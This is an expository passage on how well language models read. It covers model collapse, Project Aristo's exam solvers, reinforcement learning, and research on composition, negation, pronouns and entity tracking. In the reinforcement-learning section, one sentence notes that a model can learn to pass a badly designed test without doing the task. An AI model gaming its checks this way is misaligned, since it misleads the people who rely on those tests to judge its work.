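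Total collapse may take a very large number of generations. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined this model, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The expected number of generations before total collapse grows with the amount of text in each generation and the variety of the starting text. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before they noticed anything, though rare words and facts would be affected sooner.

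Shumailov and colleagues also tested real language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Perplexity on human text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later models also began to produce text that the first model would never have produced. Shumailov's group counted this as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, who found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 papers, reply that these results don't meet several common definitions.

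Their more important objection is that early experiments threw away all the earlier data after each generation, whereas in practice new text is added to the old. Other researchers had shown, in experiments and in proofs for simple models, that the loss grows without limit when each generation's data replaces the last, but not when the data accumulates. The loss stays bounded even if the human share shrinks towards zero, provided the production of AI text does not speed up too much.

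Some theoretical results look much worse. *Context Collapse*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of model-written data can stop a model from improving. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that adding enough human text to each round prevents collapse, but that a small, fixed proportion is not enough. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the reassuring ones, because a model can stop improving as its dataset grows without getting worse with each generation.

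The largest direct test, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), used more than a thousand models of up to three billion weights. It compared ordinary web text with web pages rephrased by a model and with new textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords and outlines.

With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixtures with textbooks also showed patterns that theories of collapse predict. One plausible reason for the difference is that the content of a rephrased page still comes from a person, while the textbooks depend much more on what was already in the weights of the model that generated them. But Kang and colleagues tested only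 a single round, which would not reveal errors that build up over generations.

Experiments suggest that training on model-written text does slow damage over several rounds. In *SIGMA* (2026), researchers trained the same base model afresh in each of 50 generations, on data that included continuations from the previous generation. One measure of the output's variety fell slightly but steadily. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a later phase of training, in which models learn to follow instructions. Training on model-written examples strengthened skills that were already strong and further weakened the weak ones, so an average score could hide the loss.

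Drift can therefore return, and it affects rare facts and weak skills most. A general breakdown looks unlikely as long as developers keep the human text they already have.

### Aristo: old and new methods on one exam

Project Aristo, the Allen Institute's attempt to pass school science exams, allows an unusually direct comparison between prediction and the older methods. It began in 2014, and the team added new methods as they appeared. One eighth-grade question is how the particles in a block of iron change when the block melts. To answer that they move more rapidly, a student has to know that melting involves heat and that particles move faster when hotter.

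By 2019 Aristo had eight programs, which the team called solvers. Each chose an answer independently, and the system combined their choices.

| Solver | How it chose an answer |
|---|---|
| IR | Searched for a sentence containing both the question and the answer |
| PMI | Measured how often parts of the question and the answer occur together |
| ACME | Linked question and answer through a list of scientific terms |
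| TupleInference | Connected question and answer through a network of extracted triples |
| Multee | Judged whether retrieved sentences imply the answer |
| QR | Worked out how more or less of one quantity affects another |
| AristoBERT | Used the language model BERT to score each answer |
| AristoRoBERTa | Did the same with RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text |

TupleInference, which is on the list, used triples from Open Information Extraction and so descends directly from TextRunner. BERT and RoBERTa are early transformers that learned to fill in words hidden from a sentence, a task closely related to predicting the next word. The team trained them further on general reading tests and then on science questions. For each possible answer, the solver retrieved relevant sentences from a collection of text and gave them to the model with the question and that answer. The model processed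 these sentences without turning them into triples.

In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019), in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on questions from the New York State exam for that grade and over 83% for the twelfth grade. Its two language-model solvers dominated the results on every set of questions. When one of them, AristoRoBERTa, got a question wrong, the full system usually did too, despite having seven other solvers.

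To check whether Aristo was exploiting clues in the answers, the team trained a version of AristoRoBERTa that was given only the answer options. It scored 38%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the options contained some clues, but far too few to explain the main result. The team also added four wrong options to each question, choosing ones that fooled Aristo, and retrained it on the harder questions. Scores fell by about 10% on average. Aristo also scored 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams of 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began.

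Aristo's 91.6% score comes only from 119 multiple-choice questions without diagrams, a type that makes up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Nearly half of the exam's questions involve a diagram and ask for an answer in the student's own words, and Aristo could not attempt those. Choosing among four options is also easier than producing an answer, because weak evidence can be enough to rank the options.

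AristoRoBERTa's mistakes show that, since the pipelines, finding the right sentence had become a bigger problem than interpreting it. Clark and colleagues looked at 30 of its wrong answers. In 17 of them, the search had found nothing to support the correct answer. The solver had good evidence and still chose wrongly in only four, as when it picked astronomical units over light years for the distance to other solar systems. If the sample was typical, errors of this kind occurred on about 3% of all the questions in the set.

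Another eight mistakes were on questions that each described a specific situation. In one, a student gives different amounts of garlic to samples of a fungus, and the question asks for the independent variable. Aristo chose the growth of the fungus. No retrieved sentence could have helped, because the answer depends on following the experiment in the question.

The team also tested individual skills without training Aristo on them. It scored 94% on simple questions containing "not" and 80% to 98% on questions that combined two to five properties. When the team reversed a comparison, for example by asking about a positive effect instead of a negative one, Aristo got both versions right 67% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it scored only 6% on counting how many objects somebody was holding, which is worse than chance, because it kept answering "three".

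### Scale and reinforcement learning

Clark and colleagues thought a machine that had mastered a textbook should also be able to answer open questions, explain its answers, discuss them with a user and design an experiment. They considered these tasks largely beyond the technology of the time. Language models now do all of them, after developers greatly increased the scale of pretraining and added other kinds of training.

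Neural networks had usually learned a single task, such as translation, from examples people had labelled. Larger models trained on more text turned out to handle many tasks without separate training for each. Meta trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion.

After pretraining, developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the more successful ones more likely. People may judge the attempts, or a program may check them, for instance by running the model's code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. Many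 models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

Reinforcement learning brings back part of the bootstrapping loop, because the model learns from its own output. Unlike in NELL, an external check decides which attempts count as successes. A program that fails its tests receives no reward, however high a probability the model gave it. A badly designed test offers less protection, because a model can learn to pass it without doing the task.

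OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much each stage contributed. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code excluded from their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to models that reason.

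That may go a little too far, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer in between. If newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the figures could hide some progress. Other evidence supports Mowshowitz, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index combining many tests began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with public weights. Among those with the same pretraining loss, newer models still scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast as those of the best public models overall.

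Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The loss was measured on a small set of code, so the exact rate is uncertain. According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If a model gave every correct token the same probability, that probability would be 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

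## What a sentence says

In 2019, Marcus and Davis described four things people do whenever they read a sentence, and they thought deep learning had no proper way to do them. Readers build the sentence's meaning from its parts, account for the word "not", choose the right sense of each word and work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each seemed to need structure or knowledge that word statistics could not supply. Current language models can do all four to some degree, but they handle "not" much less reliably than the rest.

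### Building meaning from parts

*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* analyzes the sentence "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth". "Moon" and "earth" refer to objects, "240,000" is a number and "mile" is a unit. The number and unit combine into a length, and the sentence means that the two objects are that far apart. The same steps work for a sentence nobody has written before, such as "The library is 731 miles from the volcano", but a program that knows only which words tend to occur together has no basis for interpreting it.

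A classical program could use a template with slots for two places and a distance, but like the older reading programs, it would need another template for each rewording.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had raised a similar objection to neural networks in 1988. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", an ability called systematicity. A system that stores a sentence as a relation between two people has this ability almost automatically. A neural network isn't guaranteed to have it, because it could learn to handle one of the sentences and not the other.

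*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested the objection experimentally. Its test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network must translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. The words always combine in the same way, so a learner that has worked out what "twice" does can apply it to any action.

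They trained 180 versions of the recurrent networks then in use, which read one word at a time, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

| Commands in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
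| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from the actions in the training data. "Walk left" also involves a left turn, so that action appeared in many contexts even though the phrase "turn left" appeared only on its own. The jumping action appeared only with the command "jump" on its own. A person who knew "run", "run twice" and "jump" would understand "jump twice" at once, but the networks had no rule for "twice" that they could apply to a new verb.

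Even the successes looked odd, since one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". Results improved gradually with more examples. After training on 8 different combinations with "jump", a network got 38% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88%. The networks could generalise, but they needed far more examples than a rule would require.

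Transformers alone did not solve the problem. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that on COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical forms, they scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of combination and 16% to 35% on new ones. Researchers later designed methods that score almost perfectly on SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that these methods need extra training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at scale outside such tests.

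Tests of composition have weaknesses too. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) notes that incidental features of the logical forms in COGS, one such test, change the results significantly, and that different tests rank the same models in different orders. At least some of the tests must therefore also measure something other than composition.

### Training a network to combine words

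Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that an ordinary transformer could learn to combine words systematically if it was trained on that skill. They trained a small one, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 miniature languages. In each language, some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means red and "fep" means "show the previous circle three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles.

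The network received a few translated examples from a language and a new phrase to translate. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorising them was useless. To do well, the network had to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them.

Lake and Baroni then compared the network with 25 people on a language that was new to both. People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The researchers had added human-like mistakes to the training answers, at about the rate people make them, which makes the close match less impressive. The best version of the network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer.

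They also adapted the method to SCAN. The error rate on new combinations with "jump" was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with normal training. But the network still failed on every command that needed a longer sequence than those in training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found more failures. They took a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic and gave it 100 other phrases in the same kind of language. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none. On one phrase, it did much worse when the new colour was yellow than when it was green. After training on rules that repeat something two to eight times, it could not learn a rule that repeats something once or nine times.

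Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that systematic behaviour would not have answered the original challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could be made to behave systematically, but they wanted to know why human minds always do. A network that sometimes learns to do so does not explain that. The explanation matters for a theory of the mind, but machine reading only requires the behaviour to be reliable.

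Unlike a tiny network trained on coloured circles, large language models see an enormous variety of combinations in ordinary text, but they have still had trouble with invented words. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's miniature languages. *DecompSR* (2025) tested two later models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, on questions about where things are in relation to each other. Both scored 99% on the simplest questions in English. When nonsense words replaced the English ones, GPT-4o fell to 37% and o4-mini to 51%. On five-step questions, o4-mini scored 65% in English and 34% with nonsense words.

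These drops overstate the difficulty of composition. The models had no dictionary for the nonsense words and had to infer their meanings by comparing a few passages with English versions, so a wrong answer could come from a misunderstood word. Newer models have also replaced both models. Still, the results suggest that the models' ability to combine meanings was tied to familiar vocabulary, as it would not be for a program applying explicit rules.

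Current models combine the meanings of familiar words well. They have no difficulty with the sentence about the moon or its rewordings. They also write working computer programs, in which one misplaced part can change the whole result. Writing such programs takes much more composition than anything in SCAN.

### The word "not"

Somebody asked Apple's assistant Siri for the nearest fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's, and it listed three branches of McDonald's. Marcus and Davis thought this showed a general weakness of deep learning. Statistics can connect "king" with "queen", but Wendy's and Burger King are not particularly associated with the word "not", and people seldom describe them as "not McDonald's". A traditional program would list fast food restaurants and remove the ones on a second list, but deep learning had no such operation built in.

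"Not" is difficult for a predictor because it can go with almost any word and doesn't indicate the answer by itself. A reader also has to work out how much of the sentence it covers. "She didn't leave because she was tired" can mean that she stayed because she was tired, or that she left for another reason.

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) removed a word from factual statements and had early language models fill it in. BERT completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. Its other completions stated that a beagle is not a type of dog and that Platonism is not named after Plato. It got a few negated statements right, such as that Lexus is not owned by Ferrari.

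Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. If the most similar sentence a model has seen is a positive one, the model tends to fill in the word from that sentence. They also trained BERT from scratch on artificial statements, half of them containing "not". It memorised these but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new sentences perfectly. They concluded that deep learning seemed to need new architectures to handle such sharp distinctions, although their own result showed that the existing one could learn negation from labelled sentences.

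*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Truong and colleagues that larger language models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, until developers trained them to follow instructions.

The problem has lasted into 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) wrote about 105,000 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", drawing on six existing tests of facts, reasoning and images. For each model, they took the pairs where it got the positive question right and counted how often it gave the same answer to the negative one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Across all eight models, the figure ranged from 37% to 71%.

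These rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a reader might reasonably take the "not" for a typing mistake. The purpose is clear when someone asks for somewhere to eat other than McDonald's. Also, neither commercial model was its maker's strongest.

But strange questions cannot be the whole explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that models' accuracy changes greatly depending on whether a negation uses "not" or a prefix, as in "improbable", even when the meaning is identical. It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun, in which models with public weights endorsed an action 77% of the time when their instructions prohibited it with a simple negation.

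### How a transformer processes "not"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked inside six small open models to see where negation goes wrong. The models were given unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each with one correct and one incorrect ending to score. They scored the correct ending higher for 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but for only 45% to 58% of the negative ones, where guessing would give 50%.

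Adding "not" still moved the models' scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but not always far enough to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced the process through the layers of the two models they examined most closely. Attention first carries information from "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then passes on a vector for "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of words like "mammal". The same layers also lower the scores of words related to amphibians, but to a lesser extent.

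Attention in later layers works against this by responding to "amphibian" alone and raising the score of "frog". Disabling this later attention raised accuracy on negative sentences by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

This bears directly on the claim that deep learning cannot build meaning from parts. Nobody programmed these networks to combine "not" with the word after it, but training produced a mechanism that does. However, training also produced cruder associations, which often override that mechanism.

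Yoon and colleagues found a somewhat different weakness in four open models. When the question about Spain contains "not", some attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) retrieve less information about Madrid, while others reinforce the information that the answer should be a city. Certain units in the network then favour a particular city, such as Paris. The model therefore makes Madrid less likely and a stock alternative more likely, rather than removing Madrid from the set of cities.

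This process can fail in two ways. If the original answer starts with a very high score, lowering that score may not be enough, so models repeat the original answer more often for the facts they have learned best. And if the stock alternative is the original answer, the model raises the score of the word it should avoid. For example, a model whose stock alternative for cities is Paris would have this problem when asked what is not the capital of France.

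Further training can reduce the errors. Yoon and colleagues trained one model, Gemma 3 12B, to shift its preferences more strongly when it was more confident of the original answer. It then changed its answer 97% of the time on the kind of question used in training, up from 58%, and 85% of the time on the other five kinds, up from 47%. Its scores on general tests hardly changed. The fault therefore seems to come from what the model has learned, and correcting it did not require a different architecture.

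### Choosing the sense of a word

Google Translate once translated "Je mange un avocat pour le déjeuner" as "I eat a lawyer for lunch". The French word *avocat* means both lawyer and avocado. Marcus and Davis explained that people write about lawyers much more often, especially in the Canadian parliamentary records that translation programs learn from, so the program used the more common meaning instead of the one that made sense in the sentence.

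Whether statistics conflict with sense depends on which statistics a program uses. Suppose the French word *avocat* means "lawyer" 95% of the time and "avocado" the rest. Suppose also that one in 50 sentences about avocados mentions eating one for lunch, while only one in 100,000 sentences about lawyers does. Then, out of every 100,000 uses of the word, about 100 refer to an avocado eaten for lunch and about one refers to a lawyer eaten for lunch. "Lawyer" is the more likely meaning overall, but when the sentence is about eating an *avocat* for lunch, "avocado" is about 100 times more likely.

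A transformer can use nearby words to work out which sense of a word is meant, because attention lets the vector for *avocat* (French for "lawyer" or "avocado") draw on *mange* ("eats"). Most words have several senses, so pretraining constantly trains a model to do this.

The word that shows which sense is meant is sometimes hard to identify. Marcus and Davis tested Google Translate on "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays". French uses *travaille* for a person who works and *fonctionne* for a machine that works, and Google Translate chose *fonctionne*. "Telephone" comes just before "works", but the subject of "works" is "electrician", much earlier in the sentence, so choosing the right verb depends on getting the grammar right. By March 2019 Google Translate translated this sentence correctly, but it still made the old mistake without the full stop or with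 "engineer" in place of "electrician".

Current language models translate both sentences correctly. Individual examples prove little about reliability, as the missing full stop showed. The stronger reason for confidence is how much practice models get in pretraining. Some ambiguities will remain however good the models get. If someone comes in and says they just saw a bat in the garage, even a human listener cannot tell whether it was an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

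### Pronouns and Winograd schemas

Marcus and Davis gave "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer" as an example of a harder ambiguity. They accepted that statistics could settle most of the sentence. "Tried" usually means attempted and only rarely means put on trial, and "reach" next to "phone" usually means getting in touch. But "she" could refer to Elsie or her aunt, and both fit the grammar equally well.

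To work out who "she" is, a reader has to know that one person makes a call and the other answers it. The reader also assumes that people say things to be informative. Since Elsie made the call, saying that she did not answer it would be pointless, so "she" must be the aunt. Marcus and Davis wrote that deep learning could not even begin to tackle such a problem.

If the sentence ends with "but she didn't get an answer", "she" becomes Elsie. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs around 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the test with Levesque's best-known example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A program has to say whether "it" is the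 trophy or the suitcase. In the twin sentence, "small" replaces "large" and the answer changes.

Simple tricks don't work because each sentence has a twin. A program that always chose the nearest noun would get one sentence of every pair right and the other wrong, so it would score 50%, the same as guessing. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. They would reject a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining pairs were supposed to require common sense. People score about 95% on the test.

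At the only official competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that fitted the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Language models scored higher in 2019, the year Marcus and Davis published their chapter. Kocijan and other researchers reached 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences in May, and another group reached 90.1% in November with RoBERTa, one of the models behind Aristo.

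Kocijan's co-authors included Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Davis and Levesque develop the test. The group accepted that language models had beaten it and did very well at working out pronouns, but denied that this showed common sense. The test had been easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers intended, but it had not measured what they wanted it to.

Flaws in the sentences were part of the reason. Trichelair and colleagues had found in 2018 that a program could solve 37 of the 273 using word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the program must say what "it" refers to in "I have to get it repaired". People repair roofs, not fallen trees, so a program can answer without understanding the accident. Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that scores fell significantly under stricter marking and different training. They also suspected that models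 had learned some of the necessary knowledge and reasoning from their huge training texts.

More generally, Kocijan and colleagues said they had wrongly assumed that a machine would have to solve the problem the way people do. A person who understands the trophy sentence can use the same knowledge to pack a box or to see why a long article will not fit on a page. But a model trained on pronoun problems might be able to use what it learned only for pronouns. Several researchers had warned of this from the start. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that the challenge would encourage clever techniques for one narrow kind of problem without bringing anyone closer to understanding.

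This is a fair objection to treating the test as a measure of common sense, but the narrower result still holds. Marcus and Davis listed working out what a pronoun stands for among the things deep learning could not do, and a network with no hand-written rules about phones or suitcases learned to do it. Better scores on the original sentences would now add little evidence, because the sentences have been online since about 2011 and newer models may have been trained on them and their answers.

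The test also left out some ordinary uses of pronouns, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where no earlier word names the people it refers to. Its examples are one or two sentences long, so they do not show whether a model can follow several people through a story.

### How attention links words to roles

Attention is an obvious way to connect a pronoun to the right person. The query for "she" could match the key for "aunt", and the value would carry information about the aunt to the pronoun's position. Some of the best evidence that transformers do something like this comes from sentences without a pronoun. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and finding it means working out who is giving and who is receiving. Zhou and colleagues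 based part of their method on this work.

Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads in GPT-2 detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads then cause later ones to attend less to John, and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. The method works for this sentence pattern, but it amounts to choosing the name that has appeared only once, which requires no knowledge of stores or drinks. It would not help with Elsie and her aunt, who are each mentioned once.

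This and the work on "not" show that attention can learn to connect words according to their roles in a sentence. They do not establish that models work out who "she" refers to in the sentence about Elsie by using knowledge of phone calls, which Marcus and Davis thought the task required.

### Where errors remain

Current models reliably choose the right senses of common words and resolve ordinary pronouns. They also combine familiar words well, but there is weaker evidence that they can handle invented words or structures much longer than those in training. Negation is the clearest remaining weakness. A model may respond to "not" and still give the answer the word rules out, which could be serious in an instruction about what a patient must not take.

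None of this progress required the built-in lists, templates or rules that Marcus and Davis thought were missing. Training on text produced partial substitutes for them. A program that removes McDonald's from a list of restaurants will do so every time, but a language model told to exclude McDonald's may still name it, because it has learned to associate McDonald's with fast food.

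## Keeping track of the situation a text describes

The people and things in a story keep changing over many sentences, whereas a Winograd schema is only a sentence or two long. *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* takes its main example from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street, and his father guesses that it belongs to Mr. Thompson. Almanzo finds Thompson in a store and asks whether he has lost a wallet. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has lost one with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy didn't steal any.

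The text does not explain why Thompson slapped his pocket. A reader works out that he thought the wallet was there, that Almanzo's question made him doubt it, and that he was checking. Psychologists explain this kind of inference by saying that people build a situation model as they read. They then use the model, more than the exact wording, to answer questions or retell the story. For this scene the model has to cover several things:

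- Entities. There are three people and one wallet. When Almanzo asks "Is this it?", "this" is the wallet he is holding and "it" is the wallet Thompson lost, and the reader has to realise that they are the same.
- Places. The wallet goes from the street to Almanzo and then to Thompson.
- Changes. Thompson's pocket is empty by the time he slaps it, though no sentence describes the wallet falling out.
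- Beliefs. Thompson first believes that he has the wallet, then doubts it, then knows that he lost it. Almanzo knows where it is throughout.

Marcus and Davis wrote that Google Translate never builds such a model, "because it can't", and they extended the point to deep learning in general. They argued that nobody could ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket, because such questions were not part of the method. In November 2018 they gave the story to a leading question-answering program. It correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it, but named Thompson as the person who found it.

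Current language models accept any typed question, and they answer these easily, including the one about the bulge. But this is weak evidence about situation models, because the scene and most of the questions have been in print since 2019. Researchers have therefore generated new stories by computer and examined what happens inside a model as it processes them.

### Three boxes, worked by hand

Many of these experiments use objects in boxes, because the right answer is always clear. Suppose a text begins: "Box 1 contains the coin and the key. Box 2 contains the book. Box 3 is empty." Four instructions follow, and a reader can work out what the boxes contain after each one.

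| Instruction | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | coin, key | book | empty |
| Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3. | coin | book | key |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | coin, watch | book | key |
| Remove the book from Box 2. | coin, watch | empty | key |
| Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. | coin, watch | key | empty |

Box 2 ends up with the key, although no sentence mentions the key and Box 2 together. A program would answer "the book" if it repeated the opening description or if it listed every object named in the same sentence as Box 2. Both methods also get Box 1 wrong.

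But if the text had stopped after the first instruction, a program could have given the right answer for Box 2 by repeating the opening description. A test that asks mostly about things that have not changed can therefore make a program look much better than it is.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a model's internal activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many texts, save the activation vector at a chosen word in each, and label it with the fact, such as whether a certain container is empty. They train the probe on some of these vectors and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, so they only multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. Because a linear probe can compute so little, if it succeeds, the model has probably done most of the computation needed to determine the fact.

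In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied two early transformers, BART and T5, using two sets of texts. One set described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The other came from a text adventure game in which a player opens doors and picks things up. The researchers gave the models some further training on such texts and then trained probes to recover the final state of each beaker or object.

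With T5, the probe got 75.5% of the beakers right, and 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects in the game. It got all seven beakers right in only 14.3% of cases. For comparison, guessing that every beaker stayed as it started would be right 62.7% of the time, and a probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%. The trained models therefore held some information about the beakers, but the margin was not large.

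Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, showed that even this margin was misleading. In 87.6% of the beaker questions, the beaker either had not changed or ended up empty, often because of a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right on 86.8% of these questions and on 3.1% of the rest, which required combining the starting state with later changes.

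Another problem with probes is that a model may contain information without using it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They conclude that the model computes whether a statement is true partway through its layers, even when it then answers wrongly. But the probe shows only that the vectors for true and false statements differ. That difference affects what the model writes only if another part of the model responds to it.

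To find out whether it does, researchers replace or alter a vector while the model is running and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Li and colleagues took two texts that began with the same beakers. In one text the first beaker was then drained, and in the other the second was. They copied the vectors for the second beaker from the run in which it was drained into the other run. This produced a combination that neither text described, with both beakers empty. They then had the model write the next instruction.

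T5's instructions made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the two original runs. If the vectors had no influence, the model should have kept pouring from the second beaker as often as before, so the vectors affected what it wrote next. But draining a beaker is one of the easy cases that Kim and Schuster identified, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could follow a series of changes.

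### Following objects from box to box

Kim and Schuster designed a harder test. It describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, then gives up to twelve instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 4 contains" by naming every object in the box and no others. The researchers compared each model with a program that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box.

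GPT-3 and two versions of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Only GPT-3.5 did better than guessing, and after seven changes to a box it still gave the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. It did slightly worse when the worked examples in the prompt used different words from the test, such as "container" for "box". Its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing as the number of changes grew when the instructions did not name the objects, as in "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2".

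Only the models trained on large amounts of computer code passed the test, including one that had no training on human feedback. Understanding a program requires knowing the value of each variable at each point, so code may give a model more practice at tracking changes than stories do. Kim, Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal examined this idea in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) by comparing ordinary models with versions that had further training on code. A model with 13 billion weights began to track changes reliably after training on an extra 500 billion tokens of code, and one with 7 billion weights did so only after far more code.

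The box test may still be a poor guide to ordinary reading, because people would need to take notes, or at least reread the text, to do it. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, instead wrote short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves up to four objects between drawers, bags and boxes. They gave the stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer a question about where an object was.

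With people who scored below 50% excluded, readers who had to write down the location got 87.2% right for the simplest stories and 65.0% for stories with three objects. Accuracy did not clearly depend on where in the story an object appeared, so the readers' trouble seems to have come from the number of things they had to follow. People, too, often make do with a rough situation model.

For the smaller language models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, such as "Later, Dora picked up the photo from the bag" and the same sentence with "drawer" instead of "bag". A model with 410 million weights did about as well as people who chose between two options. Two models with about 70 billion weights made almost no mistakes. When the researchers replaced "key" with the invented word "kel", or wrote that somebody put a cathedral in a drawer, scores changed by no more than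 three percentage points, so the models cannot have been relying on where keys usually are.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the box test, because the two tests require different things. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron give, the answer is always the destination in the last sentence where the object is moved. A program could find that sentence and copy the place without keeping track of anything else. In the box test, a model has to say what a container holds, which may depend on several sentences about different objects. The small models' success therefore shows that they can connect an object with its latest location, which is only part of a situation model. It also doesn't show that models can learn to do this without code, since both families of small models had some in their training data.

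### Connecting names with the right facts

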